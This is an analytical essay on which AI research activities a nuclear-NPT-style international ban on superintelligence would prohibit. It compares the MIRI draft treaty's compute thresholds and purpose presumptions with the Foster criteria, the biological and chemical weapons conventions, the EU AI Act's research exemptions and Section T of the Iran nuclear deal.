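# Which AI research activities would count as prohibited preparation under an NPT-style ban

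## What the nuclear treaty forbids and what an equivalent ban on AI would forbid

Most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty has been joined by 191 states. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators now propose a similar ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet built ASI, so a ban would mainly restrict preparation, meaning work that brings ASI closer, whether or not anyone ever builds it. Much of that work looks like ordinary computer science. The NPT's drafters faced a similar problem, because a country that learns to make its own reactor fuel also learns much of what it needs to make a bomb, and they left much of it unresolved.

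### Articles II, III and IV of the NPT

The NPT classes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as "nuclear-weapon states" and every other member as a "non-nuclear-weapon state". In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes in *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* that Article II does not stop the nuclear-weapon states from developing and building new weapons.

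Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states accept "safeguards", which are monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check whether the nuclear work they present as peaceful really is. The inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Goodman (2026), who worked on NPT policy at the US State Department for three decades, writes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the treaty recognises a right states already had and makes its exercise conditional on Articles I to III (Article I is the nuclear-weapon states' promise not to pass weapons on). Article IV does not protect a programme that a state runs in secret or that makes weapons.

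Uranium enrichment shows how much room this leaves. The same process produces reactor fuel and, if continued, material for the core of a bomb. The NPT does not mention it. Goodman writes that during the negotiations the United States told other governments they could enrich uranium and stockpile the product so long as both stayed under safeguards, and the Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate in 1968. A state can therefore come quite close to a weapon lawfully. According to the Monitor, Japan holds 45.7 tonnes of separated plutonium, some of it stored in Britain and France. That is enough for thousands of weapons, and Japan remains a member in good standing.

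Inspectors generally presume that work under safeguards is peaceful, but a state can lose that presumption. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had been pursuing undeclared nuclear activities, and its board later found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States also concluded that the secret programme aimed at weapons, which would violate Article II.

The treaty does not define "manufacture". It obviously covers assembling a warhead and not running a declared power reactor, but the text gives no rule for activities in between, such as calculating how a bomb core compresses or testing a detonator. In 1968 the United States offered the Foster criteria, its own account of which facts would count as evidence of manufacture, but the parties never wrote them into the treaty.

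### Two proposals for a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 campaigners published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short appeal signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other citizens. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. It has no rule for deciding which research counts as development, which is reasonable for a petition, but a treaty would need one.

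The most detailed attempt to supply one came a month later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its fifteen articles, the parties would cap the computation used to train an AI system, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored sites, and restrict research that either advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A technical body would run the system day to day. Penalties would range from sanctions to, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on sites where someone was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues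 present the treaty as an illustration, describe many of their numbers as guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is broad because it assumes that superintelligence would probably cause extinction, so a reader who thinks extinction unlikely will find many of its restrictions out of proportion.

The MIRI draft borrows its preamble and the shape of its first article from the NPT, but it drops that treaty's division of states into two classes. No state has a superintelligence to keep, and the United States and China would accept the same prohibition as everyone else. But those two countries would have more power than the others, since they would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. Large permitted training runs would also need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. States that stayed out would lose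 access to AI chips. The parties would be "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, which is much weaker than the NPT's "inalienable right" to peaceful uses, although the draft expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

### How far back each verb reaches

The verb in a prohibition determines how much preparation it covers. "Manufacture" covers the least. According to the Monitor, it ordinarily means using machinery to turn inputs into outputs, which suggests physical production more than desk work.

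The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 to outlaw the weapons for all its members alike, also bans parties from "developing" them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an independent project, takes this to cover any activity intended as preparation for production, including research, computer modelling of weapons and tests of key components. It also includes sub-critical tests, which use conventional explosives to simulate parts of a nuclear explosion without an uncontrolled chain reaction. This interpretation is not a ruling by the parties, and it depends heavily on intention. For example, a missile guidance system that could serve conventional or nuclear warheads counts as prohibited development only if its makers intend it for nuclear ones.

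Article I of the MIRI draft prohibits more than developing ASI. Parties may not "seek to develop" it, so a laboratory that tries to build ASI and fails still puts its government in breach. Parties also may not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward" ASI, whatever their purpose. This could cover a team that wanted only a better translation system but found a training method that brought ASI much closer. Scher and colleagues defend the phrase by arguing that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so the agreement has to prevent accidents as well as deliberate projects. They contrast it with the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which covers only lasers designed to blind and would not stop someone from making one by mistake.

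Taken alone, "materially advance" could cover most of machine learning. The draft narrows it with the qualifier "as described in this Agreement" and with a definition that leaves the details to Articles IV to IX, which cover training, chips, research and verification. On the natural reading, an activity is forbidden only if one of those articles covers it, so a dangerous new method that none of them mentions stays legal until the technical body amends the rules. If negotiators treated the articles as examples, the gap would close, but no researcher could be sure which papers they could legally write.

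Under the NPT, work inside the inspection system is presumed to be peaceful. The MIRI draft reverses this presumption for AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation. Under Article II, such development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an inspector would not have to prove the developer's intent.

### How a frontier model is made

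A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, which engineers do not set by hand.

Training sets the model's parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the network and has it predict, for example, the next fragment of a sentence. A training algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model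 from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP a second, so it would need roughly 128 years to do the job alone. A thousand of them would need about 47 days, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

Post-training is all later training that changes the parameters. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to success. This turns a model that could only continue a text into one that follows instructions or reasons through a proof.

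Both stages depend on algorithms: the design of the network, the rule for updating its parameters, and the method of splitting the work across thousands of chips. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

Agent scaffolding is software around a finished model that gives it tools, a memory or a planning loop, or runs many copies at once, so that it can do more without any change to its parameters. The MIRI draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" covers network designs, training algorithms, and the selection and generation of data. It excludes anything that does not change the parameters, giving prompting as the example, so on its face it also excludes most scaffolding.

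### Pairing AI precursors with nuclear ones

Five kinds of work feed into a more capable AI system and could fall under a ban. Each has a rough nuclear relative.

| AI precursor | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What they share | How nuclear law treats the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale training experiments | Sub-critical tests | Both try out part of the process below the size that yields the forbidden thing | "Develop" in the 2017 treaty covers such tests, on the Monitor's reading |
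| Research on better algorithms | Weapon-design research and computer modelling | Both produce knowledge, which outsiders can hardly see | "Develop" covers this too, on the same reading |
| Stockpiles of AI chips | Enrichment plants and stocks of enriched uranium | Both have large civilian uses and shorten the time to a forbidden system | The NPT permits them under safeguards |
| Training data | Natural uranium | Both are fairly common raw materials that need heavy processing | Article IV protects peaceful use |
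| Agent scaffolding | Missile guidance and similar delivery technology | Both extend what an existing device can do | The 2017 treaty covers guidance only if its makers mean it for nuclear weapons |

Chips are a good match for centrifuges because an owner can switch either from civilian to forbidden work, and neither gets used up. Scaffolding is a poorer match for missile guidance, since a guidance system adds nothing to the force of a warhead, while good scaffolding can let a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

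The larger problem is that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. Every nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the Monitor counts only 15 states with plants that can produce such material. Inspectors who keep track of it can tolerate some uncertainty about what a physicist is calculating, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon from calculations alone.

Computation is the closest thing AI has to an indispensable material, so the MIRI draft bases its controls on it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so inspectors could focus on a few companies. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed. If the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms continued for three years, a developer could reach the same capability with one twenty-seventh of the computation,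 and a limit that once excluded dangerous systems would allow them. Scher and colleagues also concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and that some method other than today's neural networks might need far less hardware. Weapon designers have also found ways to use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum amount, and nobody has established a comparable minimum for AI training.

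A second difference is that no one has built a superintelligence, whereas five states had exploded nuclear weapons by 1968. Experts could therefore say with some confidence which steps led to a nuclear weapon. Whether a particular training method "materially advances" towards superintelligence is a forecast on which competent researchers will disagree, and an accused party could dispute it in good faith.

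Scher and colleagues conclude that a ban has to restrict research as well as hardware, although they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. Their argument depends on algorithms continuing to improve at roughly the past rate. If progress slowed sharply, a ban could rely more on chip controls, and the case for restricting research would weaken.

### The political position in late 2026

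No government had proposed a treaty text to ban superintelligence by early December 2026, so far as public reporting shows. The United States and China were holding talks on narrower matters, and in September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

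Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This rule governs the use of AI and restricts no research. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so his remark covers far more than the systems a ban would address. MIRI's staged plan starts with joint commitments and secure channels between officials, where the incident channel would fit, but verifiable limits on training come much later.

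Legislators have proposed outright bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, noted a parallel effort in Britain. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make the ban permanent, punish attempts to evade it with up to 20 years in prison, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the MIRI draft does. It covers any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas the MIRI draft's operational test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model one short round of post-training away from human-level performance might therefore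 count as the prohibited system itself under the bill but only as preparation under the MIRI draft. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The leading American developers want conditions on AI progress rather than a ban. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would base common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an outline for legislation the same day. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes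 him as calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". However, one of his proposals would regulate preparation, because it could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

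## Judging an activity by its purpose

A purpose test judges an activity by what it is for, so the same experiment can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. Arms-control treaties have used purpose tests since the late 1960s, mainly because most of the materials and skills that go into weapons also have ordinary uses that governments want to keep.

### The Foster criteria as a working test

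After long debate over what "manufacture" meant, the NPT's negotiators settled on criteria named after William Foster, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. James Acton, a physicist who specialises in nuclear policy, quotes the longer version in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008). Under the criteria, facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Foster's examples of manufacture were building an experimental prototype of a device and producing components that "would only have relevance" to one. He added that placing an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether it complied with the treaty.

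Suppose a government suspects that a foreign firm is helping to build a bomb. If the firm is machining metal into shapes that fit only a bomb core, the shapes are strong evidence even without knowing what the engineers intended. If it is buying triggered spark gaps, which are very fast electrical switches, the purchase proves little, because hospitals use the same switches in machines that break up kidney stones. The government then has to look for other facts, such as who placed the order and how many switches a hospital would need. Regular IAEA inspections would count in the firm's favour, but they would not clear it if someone found a document describing the switches as detonator parts.

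The criteria set no stage at which manufacture begins. A physicist who models a bomb core for a weapons programme may already put the state in breach, while a very large enrichment plant that supplies reactors does not. Foster also accepted safeguarded stockpiles. The phrase "tend to show" leaves an accused state room to offer another explanation.

The NPT's ban on nuclear explosive devices applies whatever a state wants them for. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the treaty's phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" prevents a country from building a bomb on the grounds that it is for excavation. *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) quotes the analyst Robert Zarate, who concludes that peaceful nuclear energy excludes explosive technology even when its purposes are peaceful. The same reasoning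 applies to AI, because most people who hope to build ASI also hope to do good with it.

Work that does not aim at a bomb may still not be peaceful. The NPT protects "peaceful purposes" without defining them, and Jonas and Braunstein point to two military uses of nuclear material that are not nuclear weapons, depleted uranium in tank armour and fuel for naval reactors. They argue that neither should count as peaceful, whereas the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "non-military". The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice. They could forbid work that aims at ASI, or permit only work with an approved purpose, which would prohibit far more.

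### Purpose clauses in the biological and chemical conventions

Peaceful and military work overlap even more in biology and chemistry. Vaccine makers grow dangerous bacteria, and water companies buy chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons therefore define them mainly by purpose.

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example through vaccination. The article names no organism. A laboratory can keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, for instance, but it could hardly justify several tonnes. Governments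 still dispute how much defensive research the word "protective" allows.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, treats any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. Article II's permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion.

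The chemical convention refers to what the holder intends, whereas the biological one depends on whether a peaceful justification exists. Under the biological wording, an accuser can ask whether any peaceful project would need a given quantity of anthrax, without having to show what the laboratory director intended. The chemical convention's condition on types and quantities similarly lets an accuser check a claim of good intentions against the size of the stock.

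The main argument for purpose clauses is that a list covers only what its drafters know about. With a list alone, a state could invent a new agent and stay within the law until the parties amended the treaty. The parties to the chemical convention added the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, to its lists only in 2019, a year after attackers used one to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The convention's purpose clause had covered them all along. A list can also ban too much, since one that included every substance that could kill would include chlorine, which also has peaceful uses. The convention's lists, known as schedules, tell governments which chemicals to declare for inspection but do not define what is forbidden.

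A broad clause still needs someone to apply it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Article I clearly prohibited the programme, but other governments had no reliable way to find out what was happening inside the facilities.

### Acton's objection and the reply from conduct

Acton doubts that anyone can apply a purpose test reliably. He writes on Arms Control Wonk that Foster's position permits almost anything short of building a weapon, provided that the state works under safeguards and with peaceful intent, and that such intent is impossible to determine in practice.

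The purpose of a nuclear programme can be hard to determine. An energy ministry may want electricity while the generals want the option of a bomb, and both may support the same enrichment plant. Some governments want the option without having decided to build one. A new government can also change the plant's purpose immediately, without altering any equipment. Missile tests raise the same difficulty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts the test launch of a nuclear-capable missile as prohibited development under the 2017 treaty, unless the state was testing the missile's conventional capability. But it also says that the true purpose is often sabre-rattling. Observers abroad would see much the same launch whatever its purpose.

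The usual reply is that intent can be inferred from conduct, as it is in criminal trials, where juries seldom have a confession. Secrecy, military funding and the lack of any civilian use all suggest a weapons purpose. Jonas and Braunstein describe "warning signs" that US officials have disclosed, including unmarked nuclear facilities and steps that seem inconsistent with a civilian programme. They also quote Eldon Greenberg, a legal adviser to the Nuclear Control Institute, who argues for shifting the burden of proof by presuming a weapons purpose when the proliferation risk is great, no reasonable civilian justification exists, and nobody can be certain that safeguards would work.

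This reply is fairly strong against a state that hides a plant or builds one that makes no economic sense. It is much weaker against a state that declares everything, submits to inspection and stops a few months short of a weapon, because all its conduct is consistent with a peaceful programme. Conduct can also mislead. Iraq's evasiveness before the 2003 invasion helped persuade the United States and Britain that it had hidden stockpiles of banned weapons, but the search afterwards found none. So Acton goes too far if he means that purpose can never be established, but he is probably right about the cases that matter most, in which a government keeps open the option of building a weapon.

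### Applying the test to AI developers

At first sight the Foster criteria are easier to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. Governments that secretly build bombs deny it, whereas AI companies publicly state their ambitions, and such statements are the sort of facts Foster had in mind. According to Scher and colleagues, many AI laboratories have a stated goal of surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks, which is nearly a definition of superintelligence. Some also plan to automate the work that might get them there. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a plan by OpenAI to have "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since announced that, by its own measurements, it met the earlier target.

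Companies would probably stop openly declaring ambitious AI goals once a ban took effect. Such declarations help them attract investors and staff today, but under a ban they would draw inspections, and a company could do the same work while describing it as improving a coding assistant. A rule that depended on open declarations would mostly catch developers who didn't know the legal risk of making them.

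Even an open declaration might not match the legal definition. The MIRI draft defines ASI by its ability to destroy humanity, and no company lists that among its goals. The NPT's approach to peaceful explosions suggests defining the forbidden purpose as creating a system with that capability, whatever its maker hopes to do with it. But nobody knows which model would have that capability, so a developer could claim in good faith to be building something less capable.

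A further problem is that one activity can serve several purposes. A single pre-training run can produce a model that the company sells to customers, gives to its own engineers and studies in its research department. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company says AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres more efficient, improved chip design and sped up AI training, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. The same project thus combined ordinary engineering, such as running data centres more efficiently, with something supporters of a ban fear, the use of an AI system to speed up the training of its own underlying models.

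A treaty could deal with mixed purposes in several ways, each with drawbacks. A ban on work whose sole purpose was ASI would cover almost nothing. The protocol against blinding lasers is broader, covering weapons designed to blind as their sole combat function "or as one of their combat functions". An AI treaty that followed this model might prohibit the entire product line of a company whose founders hoped to reach ASI one day. A "main purpose" rule would fall in between, but the parties would have to argue about how to weigh one purpose against another.

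Foster's own examples do not help much either. The nuclear components that gave the clearest evidence were those with no other use, and AI has few of these. Chips, text, training algorithms and the code that connects them are all used to build ordinary chatbots. The nearest candidate in the MIRI draft is a category of training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits on computation. Such methods might have no lawful use, but they only help a developer avoid the treaty, and a developer could build ASI without them. The example of an experimental prototype is even less useful, because a working prototype of ASI would already be the prohibited system, whereas a nuclear prototype can sit unexploded in a laboratory. A scaled-down trial version would look much like the models that companies sell now.

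AI developers' conduct also reveals less about their purpose than conduct in a nuclear programme does. Companies routinely hide training details from competitors, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training computation for only some notable models because the others had published too little. Military funding is a poor guide because, under current conditions, Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build ASI, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. Developers will rarely lack civilian uses for their models, since more capable models generally attract more customers. An inspector could still find a hidden data centre or a large run split into pieces, and interviews with staff might reveal more, but hiding a data centre or splitting a run would already break the treaty's other rules.

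The biological convention's test, whether anything justifies the quantity, avoids the question of intent but would be hard to apply to AI. It works for anthrax because a vaccine laboratory needs grams and a weapons programme needs far more. AI has no equivalent amount. Nobody can say how capable a translation service or a coding assistant needs to be, and its customers would nearly always like it to be better, so a developer could justify a training run of any size. A treaty could solve this by limiting which justifications count, for example by accepting medical diagnosis but not general assistance, but the drafters would then be writing a list of permitted purposes.

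### The MIRI draft's presumption of purpose

Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft avoids an inquiry into intent by presuming that any unauthorised development that violates the limits in Article IV is aimed at ASI. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and requires developers to report runs above 10²² FLOP and obtain approval first.

Under Article II, a pharmaceutical company that trained a model of protein chemistry with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without seeking permission would count as aiming at superintelligence, even if all its internal emails confirmed that it had no interest in general intelligence. It might have received permission if it had applied beforehand, because the technical body can make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above the ceiling.

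The MIRI draft's test is a purpose test only in form. An inspector has to establish how many operations the run used and whether the developer had authorisation, and neither fact depends on anyone's purpose. Unlike the MIRI draft, Greenberg's proposed presumption for nuclear work applies only where no reasonable civilian justification exists, so someone still has to examine the reasons for the work.

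It is unclear whether a developer could rebut the assumption. Article II provides no procedure for doing so, although Article I commits the parties to a dispute process to minimise unnecessary enforcement action. Under another provision, a government that discovers a run above the thresholds must halt and report it, but the technical body may then allow it to resume. This suggests that the assumption is not quite a finding of guilt, since officials would be unlikely to let a run resume if they believed the developer was trying to build ASI.

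Exceeding the limits breaks Article IV whatever the motive, so the assumption probably matters most for how seriously other governments treat the breach. It makes an excessive training run count as an attempt to develop ASI under Article I, which the draft's enforcement measures, including strikes, are meant to stop. If a government finds a hidden data centre, the assumption could prevent months of argument about motives while the training continues, but it would be harsh on a university that miscounted its operations. The draft is also unclear about whether the "limits" are only the ceilings or include the duty to seek approval above 10²² FLOP. The wider reading would put many more researchers at risk.

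The risk of accidents, which led Scher and colleagues to word Article I so broadly, is also a good argument for ignoring motives altogether. They write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before its developer has trained it. Nobody builds an atomic bomb by mistake, so a nuclear engineer's purpose is a useful guide to what they will build, but an AI developer's purpose is a much poorer one. This is a more serious objection to purpose tests for AI than Acton's, because it would still apply if inspectors knew for certain what a developer intended.

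The MIRI draft still applies a purpose test to small runs. Article I's ban on seeking to develop ASI sets no minimum amount of computation, while Article IV lets anyone conduct runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval. A laboratory that announced that its hundreds of small runs were steps towards ASI would therefore comply with Article IV but apparently put its government in breach of Article I. The presumption does not apply below the limits, so an accuser would have to prove purpose from the facts, as under the Foster criteria. A laboratory that kept quiet about its goal would be very hard to catch. A harmless purpose does not fully protect small-scale research either, because Article VIII leaves research on specific applications unrestricted only if it does not also advance general capabilities towards ASI.

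### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI products and does not ban superintelligence, but it is a law in force that has to separate research from other activities. Only one of its two research exemptions depends on purpose. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer specifically creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, whatever the purpose, except for testing in real-world conditions.

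The EU AI Act's first formal amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They did not change either exemption. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the same operative wording that Pistillo analysed before the amendments. *Recital 25*, in the Act's preamble, lists the reasons for the exemptions as supporting innovation, respecting the freedom of science and avoiding undermining research.

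Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act is narrow because it exempts only models whose "sole" purpose is scientific research. As Pistillo interprets it, any second use disqualifies a model, so a company cannot claim the exemption for a model that it both sells and uses for science. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act's scope. Mixed purposes therefore count against the developer, whereas under the Foster criteria they usually help an accused state, which can point to the civilian part of its programme.

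The Act does not define "scientific research and development", but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented research". Pistillo interprets this distinction using a similar one in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He draws two criteria from this, scale and purpose. His examples of scientific AI research are work on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure in isolation, and attempts to reverse-engineer a network's internal calculations. His examples of product-oriented research are getting more use out of the same chips and training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

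Pistillo acknowledges that both criteria have limits. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data-protection law interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose alone leaves the boundary unclear, because a general finding may later help train the next generation of models. He gives the example of an AI system that devises a new way for neural networks to learn, which its developer then adopts for its future models. At the start, an official might reasonably have classified that project as science.

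The Act offers a partial way round Acton's objection by looking for purpose in documents. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition affects Article 2(6) only indirectly, through the meaning of "putting into service", and the developer writes the documents. But a regulator can compare a document with what the company did, which is easier than establishing what its managers intended.

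Other parts of the Act would work badly in a ban. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In a nuclear investigation, military involvement is a reason for suspicion. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would exempt the state laboratories that rival governments worry about most.

Article 2(8) would be an even worse model. Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exemption covers all work before deployment, from early experiments through post-training, or only part of it. On the widest reading, a company could train the world's most capable model and remain exempt until it began using it. He argues that internal use would bring a company under the Act, but accepts that this is an open question. Internal use can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The exemption makes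 sense in a law about products, since harm usually comes from use. A ban on ASI would have to apply earlier, which is why the MIRI draft requires developers to report large training runs before starting them.

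## Judging an activity by a list, a threshold or its expected effect

A treaty can avoid many arguments about intent by naming the activities it forbids. The most detailed nuclear example is Section T of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union. Most of the deal limits Iran's production of uranium and plutonium, but Section T covers the work of turning that material into a bomb. Engineers can do much of this work without having any of the material.

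### The four items of Section T

Section T of the Iran nuclear deal's *Annex I*, hosted online by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), bars Iran from four groups of activities that "could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device". Section T has no expiry date, whereas the deal's cap on uranium enrichment lasts 15 years.

Two of the bans are absolute. Iran may not design, develop, acquire or use computer models "to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also may not work with explosively driven neutron sources or special materials for them. These sources can supply the burst of neutrons that starts a bomb's chain reaction.

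The other two bans cover multi-point detonation systems and explosive diagnostic systems. Multi-point detonation systems set off an explosive charge in many places at once, which in a bomb squeezes the core evenly. Explosive diagnostic systems, such as streak cameras and flash X-ray machines, record what happens during an explosion. Iran may not build, buy or use equipment of either kind that is "suitable" for a nuclear device unless the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's eight participants, approves it for non-nuclear purposes and someone monitors the work.

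Section T therefore combines a list with a purpose test. The list determines which equipment needs a justification, and the Joint Commission then considers what the equipment is for. Iran has to justify its use of the equipment, whereas the Foster criteria require an accuser to assemble facts that point to a weapons purpose. An Iranian mining laboratory that used a streak camera suitable for developing a nuclear weapon without approval would breach Section T, whatever it was filming.

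Even the absolute ban on computer models depends partly on purpose. A program that tracks neutrons through uranium works for a reactor as well as for a bomb, so an inspector still has to ask what the user was simulating. The same annex is much more lenient about modelling centrifuges. Iran may simulate new types, including at universities, and for ten years needs the Joint Commission's approval only before it builds a prototype for mechanical testing. This is probably because centrifuges have to be built before they can enrich anything and inspectors can count them, while a bomb design leaves much less to find.

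### The 2017 dispute over technical specifications

The annex does not specify how fast a camera must be to count as "suitable". In 2017 the IAEA wanted the parties to agree on detailed technical specifications for such equipment, according to *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017) by Jarrett Blanc, who had earlier coordinated the deal's implementation at the US State Department. The agency's technical managers also wanted Iran to declare any past work or equipment that Section T covered, to give them a baseline. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's head, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification would help. Russia was reluctant to let the agency develop new tools for Section T because it had long objected to the IAEA taking on disarmament work.

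Blanc opposed both requests. He expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and he argued that a precise list of specifications might in effect license Iran to use equipment and conduct research just below the stated limits. He wanted the IAEA to investigate case by case, using context as well as existing specifications from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

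Blanc's argument is strong if the specification defines the offence, because an engineer who knows that the rule covers cameras above a certain speed can legally buy a slightly slower one. It is much weaker if the specification only determines when inspectors start asking questions, as the chemical convention's schedules do, because they can still ask about a slower camera. Blanc also gives little weight to the risk that, under vague rules, two inspectors would judge the same camera differently and Iran would complain that the agency was inventing the rule as it went along.

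Blanc could accept some vagueness because, by his account, the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of its Section T work with its existing powers, and no case had yet arisen that those powers could not handle. An AI treaty would probably produce ambiguous cases from the first week.

He also relied on Section Q of the annex, which lets the IAEA request access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency cannot settle a request within 14 days, the Joint Commission has seven days to advise on a solution and Iran has three more to carry it out. A 24-day delay matters more for a computer model, which someone can copy to a memory stick and delete in minutes, than for an enrichment plant, which is hard to dismantle and clean in that time.

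### The 2024 allegation about computer models

In September 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear programmes, alleged that Iran was "likely violating" the ban on computer modelling. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian academic papers and examined 157 closely in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*. Many used MCNP, a program from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that simulates how neutrons move through materials. A 2021 paper linked MCNP to another program to calculate how likely neutrons are to react with various isotopes, including uranium isotopes. A 2022 paper calculated the energy of the fragments produced when plutonium splits.

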